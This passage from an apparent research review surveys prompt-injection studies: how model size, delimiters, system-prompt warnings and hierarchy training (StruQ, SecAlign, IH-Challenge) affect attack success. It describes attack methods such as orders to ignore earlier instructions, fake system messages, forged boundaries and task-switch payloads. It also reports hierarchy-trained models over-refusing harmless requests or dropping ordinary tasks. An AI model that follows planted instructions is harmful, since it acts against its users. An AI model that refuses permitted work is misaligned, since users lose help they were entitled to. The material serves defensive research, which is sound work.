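The Qwen figures rise and then fall with model size, but the evidence for the fall is weak. The 4.5-point drop from 7B to 14B is only about 1.4 standard errors if the prompts are treated as independent, and they aren't fully independent because they share 40 payloads. Yu and colleagues also quantised the 14B model, rounding its weights to 4 bits each so that it would fit on one graphics card. Rounding can damage a model. In the translation study, the smallest untuned Llama 2 model seemed unable to translate without an example after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. The drop at 14B could therefore be due to size, rounding or chance.

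The rise in attack success with model size is also hard to interpret, because the smallest models failed some of the ordinary tasks. A crude correction is to assume that a model can carry out an injected command only as often as it can do the ordinary task, and to divide each attack success rate by the model's accuracy on that task. This removes most of the rise, giving 43% at 0.5B, 41% at 1.5B, 37% at 3B, 47% at 7B and 43% at 14B.

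Attack success rates differed more between model families than within the Qwen family. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are nearly the same size and both did the ordinary task perfectly, but attacks succeeded 20 percentage points less often on Llama. The largest difference between any two of the five Qwen models was 15 points.

### A robot and its labels

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested a simulated robot that reads a label on an object and passes the text to a language model, which decides whether the robot moves to zone A or zone B. The normal label named zone A. The attacker's labels named zone A and then redirected the robot to zone B with an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions, a fake system message on a new line, or imitation chat tags.

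Llama 3.3 70B went to zone B in all 100 runs of every attack, and Gemma 3n, with about 4 billion parameters, also failed every time. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B never followed the explicit order but always followed the other two labels.

This refutes the idea that size guarantees protection, but it doesn't show that larger models are more vulnerable because of their size. Dorzhiev tested one model per size class and points out that family, safety training and hosting company varied along with size. The two Llama models come from different releases, and their hosted versions are labeled "Lite" for the 8B and "Turbo" for the 70B. All 100 runs of each attack used the same text at temperature 0, so each score covers only one wording.

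The test is also odd because the robot is supposed to obey the label. A label that names zone A and then contains a correction to zone B can reasonably be read as meaning zone B. A model that chooses zone B has followed the attacker, but it hasn't necessarily broken a rule about whose instructions to follow.

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the most total parameters of any model in the test (284 billion), but only about 13 billion are active, which makes it much closer in active size to the 8B model than to the 70B one. The imitation chat tags worked on it in 61% of all runs. Dorzhiev counted the 15% of runs that timed out as failed attacks. Among the runs that finished, the rate was 72%.

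### Same sizes, opposite results

Other researchers have found small models much more vulnerable than larger ones. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), for example, describes a test in which researchers sent 94 attack prompts, gathered from Reddit, GitHub and other public sources, directly to ten open models. The attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time on Qwen 3 1.7B, 62.8% on Gemma 3 1B and 30.9% on Llama 3.2 1B. None of the 94 worked on the next size up in each family, at 3 or 4 billion parameters.

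The results for Gemma 3 clearly conflict. With these prompts, the attack success rate fell from 62.8% on the 1B model to 0% on the 4B model, but it rose from 15.6% to 61.2% when the models had to rank documents. The toy calculation allows for both results. Developers may have trained the 4B model to refuse well-known public attacks that even a 1B model can carry out, whereas the ranking attack works only on a model that can follow the ranking task. Still, the success rate was exactly zero on six models, which is surprising and suggests that the prompts were old or easy to recognise.

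Medium and large models also followed injections from real web pages less often than small ones. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 5,200 runs on 13 models, in which small models followed the injected text 4.2% of the time, medium ones 0.6% and large ones 1.2%. The page's format made a similar difference, with rates of 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML. The researchers warn that a low rate may only mean that the model failed to produce any usable output.

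Among the most capable commercial models, the larger tiers can be safer. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks succeeded in 1.3% of attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. The rate was 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also a top-tier model when Google released it. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. Nguyen and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in their coding-agent tests. The larger Llama and Gemma models were safer, but the larger Qwen 2.5 model was less safe, with attack success rising from 20.9% at 14B to 25.7% at 32B.

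Smaller models are more vulnerable to prompt injection for some model families and attacks but not for others. Anyone choosing between two sizes of a model would learn more from testing both on the intended task than from comparing their parameter counts.

### Size and delimiters in the same test

Most of these studies measure how readily a model follows injected instructions when no delimiters surround the untrusted text. A model that readily follows such instructions might still ignore them when the text is delimited. Very few researchers have varied model size and delimiters together.

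*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) includes AgentDojo results for one pair of models from the same family. With spotlighting, which in AgentDojo usually means plain delimiters, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time on Qwen 3 8B and 40.1% on Qwen 3 32B. The larger model did worse in all four AgentDojo areas. The gap was widest in Slack, where attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time on the 8B model and 66.0% on the 32B model.

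The larger model might have got less help from the markers, or it might have been easier to attack with or without them. Results for another defence in the same test, repeating the user's request, suggest the latter. With that defence, attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time on the 8B model and 31.7% on the 32B. The odds of a successful attack were about 3.4 times as high on the larger model with spotlighting, and 3.6 times as high with the repeated request. If the larger model had particular difficulty with markers, the spotlighting ratio should have been clearly higher than the other. Also, an AgentDojo attack counts as successful only when the agent completes the attacker's task, and a 32B model may finish more tasks.

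These figures can vary a good deal with the set-up. Yu, Cheng and Liu, who also used AgentDojo, measured 25.1% for the same 32B model with delimiters and the "Important Messages" payload.

Whetlan's test of random markers is weak evidence for the opposite, because DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted slightly more attacks than the smaller V4 Flash. Encoding is a special case because it needs a model capable enough to read the encoded text. The delimiter test by Nguyen and colleagues covered five models, but no two were different sizes of the same generation.

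A few results on single small models also leave open how failure varies with model size. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a test of Qwen 2.5 1.5B with and without a protective rule in the prompt. The most effective type of attack succeeded about 50% of the time without the rule and 46% with it, a difference of about one attack in the 24 tried under each condition. The model appears to have been too small to apply the rule.

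But Qwen 3 4B, the smallest model of known size in the defence tests by Nguyen and colleagues, had the lowest attack success rate of the five (1.4%) when the prompt repeated the instruction to follow only the user's marked task. The two tests used different attacks and rules, and the models differ in generation as well as size, so comparing them can't show how large a model has to be before a rule works. The Qwen 3 4B result does show that 4 billion parameters can be enough for a rule to stop nearly all of a fixed set of attacks.

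## Benchmarks of the instruction hierarchy

In a hierarchy benchmark, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions of different rank and count how often it follows the higher one. Attack tests instead measure how often a payload works. The lower instruction in a hierarchy benchmark doesn't have to be an attack, and may be a user's ordinary request for French when the developer has specified English. One benchmark from 2026 includes runs with and without a warning about untrusted text, which show how much the warning helps each model.

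### How researchers score a conflict

In the village hall example, suppose the user asks an agent to summarise the minutes, which it fetches with a tool. In the conflict version, the minutes contain the request for a limerick. That request has no authority because it is in tool output, so the model passes if it writes no limerick. The control version uses the minutes without that request, because a model that can't summarise minutes at all would otherwise look disobedient.

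The compliance rate is the share of conflicts in which the model follows the higher-priority instruction. Suppose model A passes 90% of controls and 72% of conflicts, while model B passes 60% of controls and 54% of conflicts. A has the higher compliance rate, but its score drops 18 points from controls to conflicts, while B's drops 6. A therefore keeps 80% of its control score, and B keeps 90%. Some benchmarks report the compliance rate, some the drop and some the ratio of the two scores, so they can rank the same two models differently.

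When the lower instruction comes from a tool, the compliance rate is roughly 100% minus the attack success rate.

### The picture in early 2025

In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,538 examples covering nine tasks, such as following format rules, translating, guarding a password and using tools. To get a reference score, they merged all instructions into one user message with no conflict. They tested 13 models at temperature 0.

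GPT-4o scored 91.9 out of 100 without conflicting instructions and 70.0 with them. The best open model, Qwen-2 72B, scored 47.8 with conflicting instructions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 92.3 without them, slightly higher than GPT-4o, but only 14.0 with them. In the task where an attacker had added an instruction to a tool's output, GPT-4o scored 62.5 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.

An instruction's tone affected the models more than its rank. On text-generation tasks, the models' average score was 50.6 when the higher-ranked instruction was strict and the lower-ranked one mild, and 10.4 when the higher-ranked one was mild and the lower-ranked one strict. Stating the order of priority in the system message made little difference. Llama's average rose from 14.0 to 17.1, while GPT-4o's score on the tool tasks fell from 63.2 to 56.0.

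Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) used simpler tests in *Control Illusion*. The system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs of constraints, then swapped which message held which constraint, for a total of 1,200 prompts. The six models followed a single constraint 74.8–90.8% of the time. When the two messages conflicted, the models obeyed the system message 9.6–45.8% of the time on average, depending on the model.

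Every model's overall average was below 50%, which is worse than it looks because a model could score 50% while ignoring rank. Each constraint took the higher rank in half of the prompts, so a model that always wrote in lower case, for instance, would obey the system message in half of the prompts about capital letters. The averages were low partly because some replies satisfied neither constraint, but Qwen 2.5 7B also did what the user asked every time the messages disagreed about language.

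When Geng and colleagues also told GPT-4o that it must always follow the system constraint, the rate at which it did so rose from 47.0% to 63.8% on short prompts, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% on longer ones. Labelling the two constraints and stating which took priority helped every model, but this is hard in practice because the developer would have to find and label the conflicting instruction before the model reads it.

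### IH-Benchmark

Newer models do much better on average, but they differ greatly from one another. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 configurations at HiddenLayer, a security company. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so GPT 5.4 appears three times. The benchmark has 2,688 scenarios, 2,323 with a conflict and 365 controls. Each scenario was run five times on every configuration, for a total of 430,080 runs.

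In 499 of the conflicts, the user contradicts the system message. In the other 1,824, text returned by a tool contains instructions meant to change what the model does for the user. Some of these tool scenarios start with the tool's reply already in the conversation, so the payload is in every model's context. In the rest, the model works as a coding, shopping or health support agent in a simulated environment and has to call the tool itself, which it did in 98.3% of those runs.

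| Configuration | User contradicts system | Tool text contradicts user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 61.7% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

A model's overall score is the average of its two columns, and the overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Qwen to 97.8% for GPT 5.4. The columns are strongly correlated (0.83), but a developer can't rely on the first to predict the second. Grok, for example, upheld the system message about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did, yet followed nearly four in ten of the instructions planted in tool text.

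Qwen passed 97.9% of the tool controls, where nothing interfered with the user's task, so general incompetence doesn't explain its 5.4% result. It followed almost any instruction it encountered while doing the task.

A model can pass most of these tests by refusing to do anything, so McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 passes from the tool scenarios to see whether the user's task had been done. About 96% of the replies completed the task fully or substantially, and fewer than 1% did not attempt it. The sample excluded two kinds of scenario where completion depends on the agent's actions rather than its reply.

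The scoring seems sound. Software rules decide most scenarios, and 1,103 also use a language model as judge. The judge's verdicts matched human labels on all 300 replies checked, but these included only 60 for each of five kinds of judgement, so its error rate on any one kind could still be as high as about 5%.

### Harmless instructions work best

McCauley and colleagues sorted the tool conflicts by what the model was supposed to protect. Mean compliance was 80.3% for limits on disclosing information and 77.7% for limits on which actions to take. It was only 49.8% for the format of the reply, where a payload might be an instruction to use an emoji, capital letters or another language.

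Some models showed an extreme form of this pattern. Grok 4.20 without reasoning kept to the disclosure limits 87.9% of the time and to the format 3.6% of the time. If it resisted injections because it recognised them as tool output, it should have resisted both kinds. It more likely reacted to the content of the request, since leaking another customer's details looks wrong whoever asks for it and adding an emoji doesn't. Ye and colleagues similarly argued that models learn to recognise attacks without learning to track who is speaking.

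Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. OpenAI wants its models to follow some low-risk instructions in tool output, and a model trained that way could mistake a formatting request for part of the document's normal instructions, which would be a milder mistake than leaking data. But this doesn't excuse the weak result when the payload asked the model to misreport what the tool had returned, where mean compliance was only 45.4%.

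The kinds of conflict are also tested unevenly. The disclosure figure comes from 48 scenarios built around two requests, one to a coding agent and one to a health support agent. The format figure comes from 576 scenarios and six kinds of request. McCauley and colleagues weight each category equally, so a disclosure scenario counts 12 times as much as a format scenario in the tool average. Their aim of keeping large categories from dominating small ones is reasonable, but the weighting means that 69.6% isn't the share of scenarios passed.

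Overall scores varied little across the five runs, with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points, but each run used the same scenarios, so another set of payloads might still produce a different ranking.

### Size and reasoning

Gemma 4 31B, with 31 billion parameters, resisted planted instructions far better than Qwen 3 235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. Reasoning explains only part of the gap, since Gemma still scored 77.7% with reasoning off. The comparison is a good reason not to use size as a proxy for safety, although it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different developers and generations.

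Within families, larger models did not always score higher on the benchmark, as in the comparisons of size in the previous section. With medium reasoning, GPT 5 nano scored 53.6% on tool conflicts and GPT 5 mini scored 86.8%. Among the Claude 4.5 models, Haiku (92.2%) did slightly better than Sonnet (90.6%), and Opus scored 100.0%. The larger of the two Qwen 3 models scored 5.4%, while the smaller one, Qwen 3 Next 80B-A3B, scored 16.7%.

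The amount of reasoning had a more regular effect. McCauley and colleagues ran seven models at more than one reasoning setting, and in all seven, more reasoning meant higher compliance on tool conflicts. GPT 5.4 went from 81.2% with no reasoning to 94.2% with low and 97.2% with medium. Gemma 4 26B-A4B went from 57.8% to 83.8%. For most of these pairs the weights are the same, so neither size nor age can account for the difference. (Grok 4.20 is a possible exception, because xAI offers its reasoning and non-reasoning versions as separate models.)

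### What a warning is worth

The most useful part of the benchmark for judging a delimiter defence is the system message in the tool scenarios, which has three versions. The first has no instruction about trusting tool output, the second has a brief instruction to treat it as untrusted, and the third adds a detailed warning about prompt injection. Mean compliance was 63.4% with the first, 69.3% with the second and 76.2% with the third.

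That looks like a modest, dependable gain of about 13 points. But only ten of the 32 configurations gained between 10 and 16 points, and the others gained anything from nothing to 58:

| Configuration | No warning | Brief | Detailed | Cut in odds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 84.2% | 95.4% | 99.5% | 37 times |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 63.5% | 78.0% | 91.6% | 6.3 times |
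| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% | 18 times |
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | 51.8% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 1.1 times |
| GPT 5.4, medium reasoning | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% | 13 times |
| GPT 5.4, no reasoning | 70.0% | 83.2% | 90.3% | 4.0 times |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% | 1.2 times |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 1.0 times |

The last column compares the detailed warning with no warning. For the reasoning version of Grok, the odds of failure fell from 69:31 to about 11:89, a factor of 18.

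That version of Grok and Nova 2 Lite scored 31.0% and 31.6% without a warning, but their scores were 54 points apart with the detailed warning. Grok rose from 29th of the 32 configurations to 17th, so a ranking of models also depends on which system message the tester used. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could not improve because they scored 100.0% at every level.

The earlier toy calculation assumed that models differ hugely in how much weight they give the same rule. That assumption holds up well, because on this benchmark the detailed warning lowered the log-odds of failure by anything from almost nothing to about 3.6. (These are rough figures because each one comes from an average over many kinds of payload.)

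Reasoning also seems to affect how much a warning helps. In all seven models with more than one reasoning setting, the detailed warning cut the odds of failure by a larger factor when the model reasoned more, though the difference was negligible on GPT 5 nano. Without a warning, Grok's reasoning version was easier to hijack than its non-reasoning version, at 31.0% compliance against 51.8%, but with a detailed warning it was much harder to hijack. Reasoning may give a model a chance to recall the warning before it acts, while without a warning it may just help the model carry out the planted request. McCauley and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

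Warnings seemed nearly useless in earlier results from Microsoft's tests of spotlighting and from IHEval. The new result for GPT-4o is similar, with compliance on tool conflicts at 59.5% without a warning, 59.2% with the brief warning and 66.3% with the detailed one. Several newer models gained far more, so the earlier conclusion no longer holds generally, though it still holds for Nova and Qwen.

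A stronger warning can also lower measured compliance if it requires too much. In the scenarios where the user contradicts the system message, the three levels are defined differently. The second level adds an order to ignore attempts to override the rule, and mean compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. The third also dictates the exact wording of the refusal, and the mean fell to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. A model that keeps the rule but refuses in its own words fails at this level, so the drop doesn't show that more models broke the rule.

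The user's wording also affects compliance. Mean compliance on tool conflicts was 67.7% when the user named the tool to call and 71.6% when the user described the result they wanted. On MiniMax M2.5, it rose from 51.2% to 63.2%. Describing the result may give the model a clearer task to return to after it reads the payload.

### Four ways to present the same instruction

Each tool conflict also comes in four versions, which differ in how the payload is presented:

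| Version | What it adds | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The instruction follows the tool's normal text | 75.4% |
| Breakout | Formatting that makes the tool output seem to have ended | 69.6% |
| Acknowledge | A short summary of the real content before the instruction | 69.6% |
| Switch | A request to pause the user's task and do this instead | 64.0% |

Each version keeps everything in the one before it, so the fall from 75.4% to 69.6% measures the effect of adding a forged boundary to a plain instruction. The fall to 64.0% measures the effect of the request to switch when the payload already has a forged boundary and a summary. The request might have a larger or smaller effect in a plain payload, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

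The payload in the last result may succeed more because it sounds like the user than because it tells the model to drop the user's task. The published example names that task and reads like a user who has changed their mind, and text that sounds like the user raised attack success in the experiments of Ye and colleagues. The result may therefore be consistent with the evidence that payloads work better when they fit the user's task. Testing this explanation would require a payload that makes the same request in a neutral voice.

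Individual models again reacted in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. Nova 2 Lite's compliance fell from 46.2% with the plain payload to 12.4% with the most elaborate one. Compliance in the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 rose from 50.6% to 77.2%, perhaps because an elaborate attack is easier to recognise. An attacker who added tricks to a payload because they worked on Nova could therefore make it less effective against Grok.

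Presentation made less difference with a detailed warning. Mean compliance was 14.8 points lower for the last version than for the first without a warning, and 7.9 points lower with the detailed warning. Some of that narrowing is a ceiling effect, because models that score near 100% on both versions can't differ by much. Without a warning, the odds of the switch version succeeding were 1.9 times those of the plain version, and with the detailed warning they were still 1.6 times as high.

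For some models, the detailed warning almost closed the gap between the last version and the plain one. Gemma 4 26B-A4B with reasoning rose from 45.7% to 93.5% on the last version, close to its 95.9% on the plain one. With the same warning, Nova 2 Lite scored 17.9% on the last version and 46.3% on the plain one.

### Warnings are not delimiters

IH-Benchmark never puts defensive delimiters around the tool text. The payload arrives in a tool message, so the chat format's role tags mark its source, and the system message may warn about it. The breakout version includes a boundary supplied by the attacker. The benchmark therefore tests warnings and can't show whether delimiters would have helped Nova or improved on Gemma's 99.5%.

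Its results still bear indirectly on delimiters, because a delimiter defence also relies on a rule in the prompt. If an instruction in the system message to distrust tool output hardly changes a model's behaviour, a rule about the text between two markers may not change it much either. This is only a guess, since markers could make the rule easier to apply, but it would be easy to test by running the same scenarios with and without markers at each level of warning.

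*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team with similar names, does use markers. Each marker gives an instruction a privilege number, and the model is told to follow the instruction with the higher privilege when two conflict. All the conflicting instructions are in the same message, so the model can't rank them by role tags and has to rely on the markers. The benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of privilege, and none involves an attacker.

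The best models passed fewer than half of the tasks, but this doesn't mean that they ignore markers half the time. In one part of the benchmark, a model must satisfy an average of 12.8 instructions per task, and it fails the task if it misses any of them. A model that satisfied each instruction 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 52% of these tasks.

Changing the marker format is more informative, because the tasks and the pass mark stay the same. When the same team replaced ranks, where the lowest number wins, with scores, where the highest wins, accuracy fell by more than 8% on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, even though both formats convey the same order of priority. If strong models are this sensitive to the format of clearly explained, non-adversarial markers, the choice of delimiter probably matters too.

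A difference in language can act as a kind of marker between instructions. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, wrote conflicting instructions in six languages and tested 13 models on a benchmark of 78,894 prompts. They divided each model's score with a conflict by its score without one. On 12 of the 13 models, this ratio was higher when the two instructions were in different languages, by 3.0 points on average. When tool text contradicted the user, the ratio averaged 62.0% if the two were in different languages and 55.7% if they were in the same language.

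The researchers suggest that the contrast helps a model tell the two sources apart, which may also be why datamarking works. The effect is small, and an attacker can usually choose the language of the payload. English instructions tended to be the hardest for lower-priority instructions to override, and Hindi ones were among the easiest.

### How far the scores carry

The multilingual benchmark by Moon and colleagues also shows that absolute scores mean little. Models did worse on conflicts between the system message and the user than on those between the user and a tool (45.2% against 60.9%), the reverse of the order in IH-Benchmark. The two teams tested different models, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 61% on the multilingual benchmark and 90.9% on IH-Benchmark. GPT-4o, in slightly different versions, has scored 70.0 on IHEval, 40.8% on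 the tests of Geng and colleagues and 73.7% on IH-Benchmark.

The early 2025 and 2026 results come from different benchmarks, so the jump between them doesn't measure how much models have improved. The later benchmark may be easier in some ways, because a model usually passes if it declines to follow a planted instruction, while the earlier ones also graded the quality or format of the answer. Comparisons within one benchmark are safer, as with the tests of delimiters.

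McCauley and colleagues also limited each scenario to one user message, although an agent may make several tool calls in response. Real agents often work through long conversations, in which an old tool result can influence a decision many turns later. The researchers argue that testing this fairly would require deciding how instructions change during the conversation and what then counts as obedience.

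Most of the planted instructions are harmless in themselves. The researchers chose them to distinguish following the hierarchy from simply refusing dangerous requests. This makes the benchmark a better test of whether a model prioritizes instructions by their source, but a poor estimate of the damage real injections would do.

The payloads also come from fixed templates, and none of the four presentations adds a persuasive reason such as urgency or a business purpose. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100.0% on the tool conflicts across 9,120 runs. In the public competition from the previous section, where people wrote their own attacks, 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded.

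## Model age and training to respect the hierarchy

Early chat models followed planted instructions partly because their developers had unintentionally trained them to. Instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, rewards a model for following the instructions in its input. If the model should carry out every request in the training data, it earns the same reward whether it learns to obey the user or to obey any instruction it reads. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) calls ordinary instruction tuning a core contributor to prompt injection for this reason. The Inverse Scaling Prize results are consistent with this explanation, since the large models with the highest loss on the injection task were ones that developers had tuned to follow instructions or be helpful.

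Newer models differ because developers now train them on conflicts between sources. Modern training data also consist largely of conversations labelled by role, in which models mostly do what the system message asks. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that this reinforces the hierarchy even when developers didn't design the data to do so. If so, a newer model could rank its sources better even without training on such conflicts.

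### How OpenAI trained the hierarchy in 2024

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often gave a developer's system message no more priority than a stranger's text. To change this, they built two kinds of training example.

In one kind of training example, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher one. A language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. The researchers put the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained a model to answer as if the whole request had appeared in a system message. Without such examples, a model might learn to ignore everything below the top level.

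In the other kind of example, the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. For tasks such as summarising or translating, the team treated every instruction in the text as a conflict. One language model wrote the injections, and another produced the target answers with an extra system message telling it not to follow instructions in the text. The injection sometimes worked anyway, so the team used GPT-4 to find those cases and threw them out. They then trained the model on the remaining answers without the extra message, so that it would learn to answer the way the other model had when the warning worked.

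For web browsing, "The Instruction Hierarchy" used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to produce an attacker model that planted instructions in search results. The defended model was trained to give the original answer, as if those instructions were absent. The paper assumed that the model should follow no instruction from a web page or tool, which is stricter than OpenAI's current rules.

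The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy that they had fine-tuned only on general data. Both had the same size and starting model, which is almost never true in comparisons between commercial releases. Robustness improved on all the main tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on tests that the team had deliberately left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. The injections through other tools only tested the same kind of attack in a new place, because the same attacker model wrote the payloads for training and for the test.

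The trained model refused too often on two tests. One used harmless questions about the system message, such as whether the chatbot had a browser. The other used harmless requests wrapped in text that looked like a jailbreak. Wallace and colleagues had written both tests to catch unnecessary refusals and expected few of them in normal use.

They also tried describing the hierarchy in the system message, with a numbered priority for each source. Training worked far better, though adding this message sometimes improved the trained model further.

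### Training a model to ignore a marked field

StruQ appeared two months before OpenAI's paper. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes OpenAI's work as the first response based on training, which is true only of hierarchies with more than two levels. StruQ has two levels, a prompt and a data field, marked by reserved tokens. Ordinary software searches the data for copies of these tokens and deletes them, repeating the search until none are left.

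Chen and colleagues then tuned two models that had not yet had any instruction tuning, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. They left half of the training examples alone. To the data field of most of the others they added an instruction from an unrelated example, in some cases after a forged boundary and a fake answer. The target was always the answer to the real prompt. They compared these models with copies that had ordinary instruction tuning:

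| Attack | Llama, ordinary | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Boundary forged with the real markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Payload revised by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Payload optimised using the model's weights | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The ordinary models also had plain text headings as markers around the prompt and the data, but they had not been trained to ignore what came after the data heading.

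The main difference from the delimiter defences tested earlier is that, after StruQ training, the markers need no rule in the prompt. The effect of such a rule depends on how well the model applies rules in general, whereas a StruQ-trained model has learned from thousands of examples how to treat text in the data field. But the same network still processes both the prompt and the data, so StruQ can't guarantee separation as parameterised queries do. The training did not cover some of the attacks that got through. Among the payloads that another model revised, 68% were closely related to the user's task, while the training payloads came from unrelated tasks.

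Two of the StruQ researchers, working with four others, followed this with *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024). The new team thought StruQ generalised poorly because it only raised the probability of the good answer. In a classifier with two classes, making one more likely makes the other less likely. A language model has countless possible answers, so the good one can gain probability while the answer to the payload loses almost none. SecAlign therefore trains on both. Let *G* be the good answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability before training, and let *B* be the same ratio for the answer to the payload. The loss simplifies to

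loss = ln(1 + (*B*/*G*)^β)

where β is a constant. It starts at ln 2, because both ratios begin at 1, and it falls if *G* rises or *B* falls.

None of the handwritten attacks worked against SecAlign models, and most optimised attacks worked less than 10% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the defence would generalise to future attacks.

### A model that learned the wrong lesson

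In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues applied the defence to Llama 3.3 70B and found a serious fault. The attack success rate in AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 0%, but the agent also completed only 6.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 59.8%, which would itself make it hard to hijack.

SecAlign's training always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. The model apparently learned to ignore the last instruction in the last message, so it passed security tests without tracking who wrote the instruction. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's request, and the model replied with nothing.

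Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data. They also replaced the old target answers, which came from a weaker model, with answers that the model itself gave to clean inputs. With both changes, Llama 3.3 70B completed 84.5% of ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. (The rise above the original 59.8% was peculiar to this model. Its logs showed fewer failed and repeated tool calls, for reasons the team couldn't establish.)

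The new version was also better at rewriting commands without carrying them out. It paraphrased 78.9% correctly, compared with 19.8% for the original model. But payloads optimised against the new version still succeeded 47.1% of the time on AlpacaFarm.

### Training sets from 2026

OpenAI has since released a training set for the hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the correct behaviour by going through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. If some of the replies still allowed also follow the next source's instructions, only those remain allowed. If none do, the model ignores that source's conflicting instruction and the set of allowed replies stays the same.

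Under a literal reading of this rule, the model should follow injected instructions that are compatible with the user's. If the village hall minutes include a request for a limerick after the summary, a reply can satisfy both requests, so the model should write the limerick unless the user has forbidden it. A payload that adds to the user's task is therefore harder to exclude than one that contradicts it.

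The tasks would be easy without the conflict between instructions. A system message might require the word "kiwi" or forbid the model from revealing a PIN, and a short program checks whether the reply complied. During training, an attacker model writes a lower-ranked message, tests it on the current version of the model and revises it. The attacks become harder to resist as the model improves. Some tasks contain requests that only look forbidden, such as one for a password that the system message calls "not confidential", and a model that refuses these fails.

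Training GPT-5 Mini this way had the following effects:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's static prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval2 | 88% | 91% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| Harmless requests in TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

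When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that merely look forbidden, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

They also measured how training changes the effect of defences in the prompt. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust and only slightly less capable. Such additions reduced the trained model's capability more and did little for its robustness, and some made it less robust. So reminders that a developer added for an old model may make a new one less capable without making it more robust, and may even make it less robust.

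Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, got much less even results from small open models. They generated 43,380 examples of compatible and conflicting instructions, and used a logic solver to decide which instructions should apply. They then trained the models to prefer replies that followed those instructions. These are scores out of 100 on conflicts from IHEval, before and after their best general method:

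| Conflict | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules, single turn | 33.5 | 47.6 | 13.8 | 41.9 |
| Language detection | 4.5 | 70.7 | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| Slack tool | 1.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Web page tool | 1.9 | 36.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Prompt hijacking | 13.1 | 9.8 | 19.3 | 30.6 |

The same data nearly solved the Slack conflicts on Qwen and did nothing for them on Llama. Even when the extra instructions agreed with the task, Llama's score on language detection fell from 95.4 to 47.9, as though it had learned to resist extra instructions that were helpful. A simpler variant, which only imitated the correct replies, cut Llama's score on format rules from 79.6 to 27.0 when there was no conflict. Hierarchy training can evidently make a model much worse, so knowing that a developer used it isn't enough to judge the model by.

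More surprisingly, the original Qwen3-4B, with no new training, scored 80.0 on the Slack conflicts when Yang and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. That was slightly better than the trained version.

### When more reasoning helps

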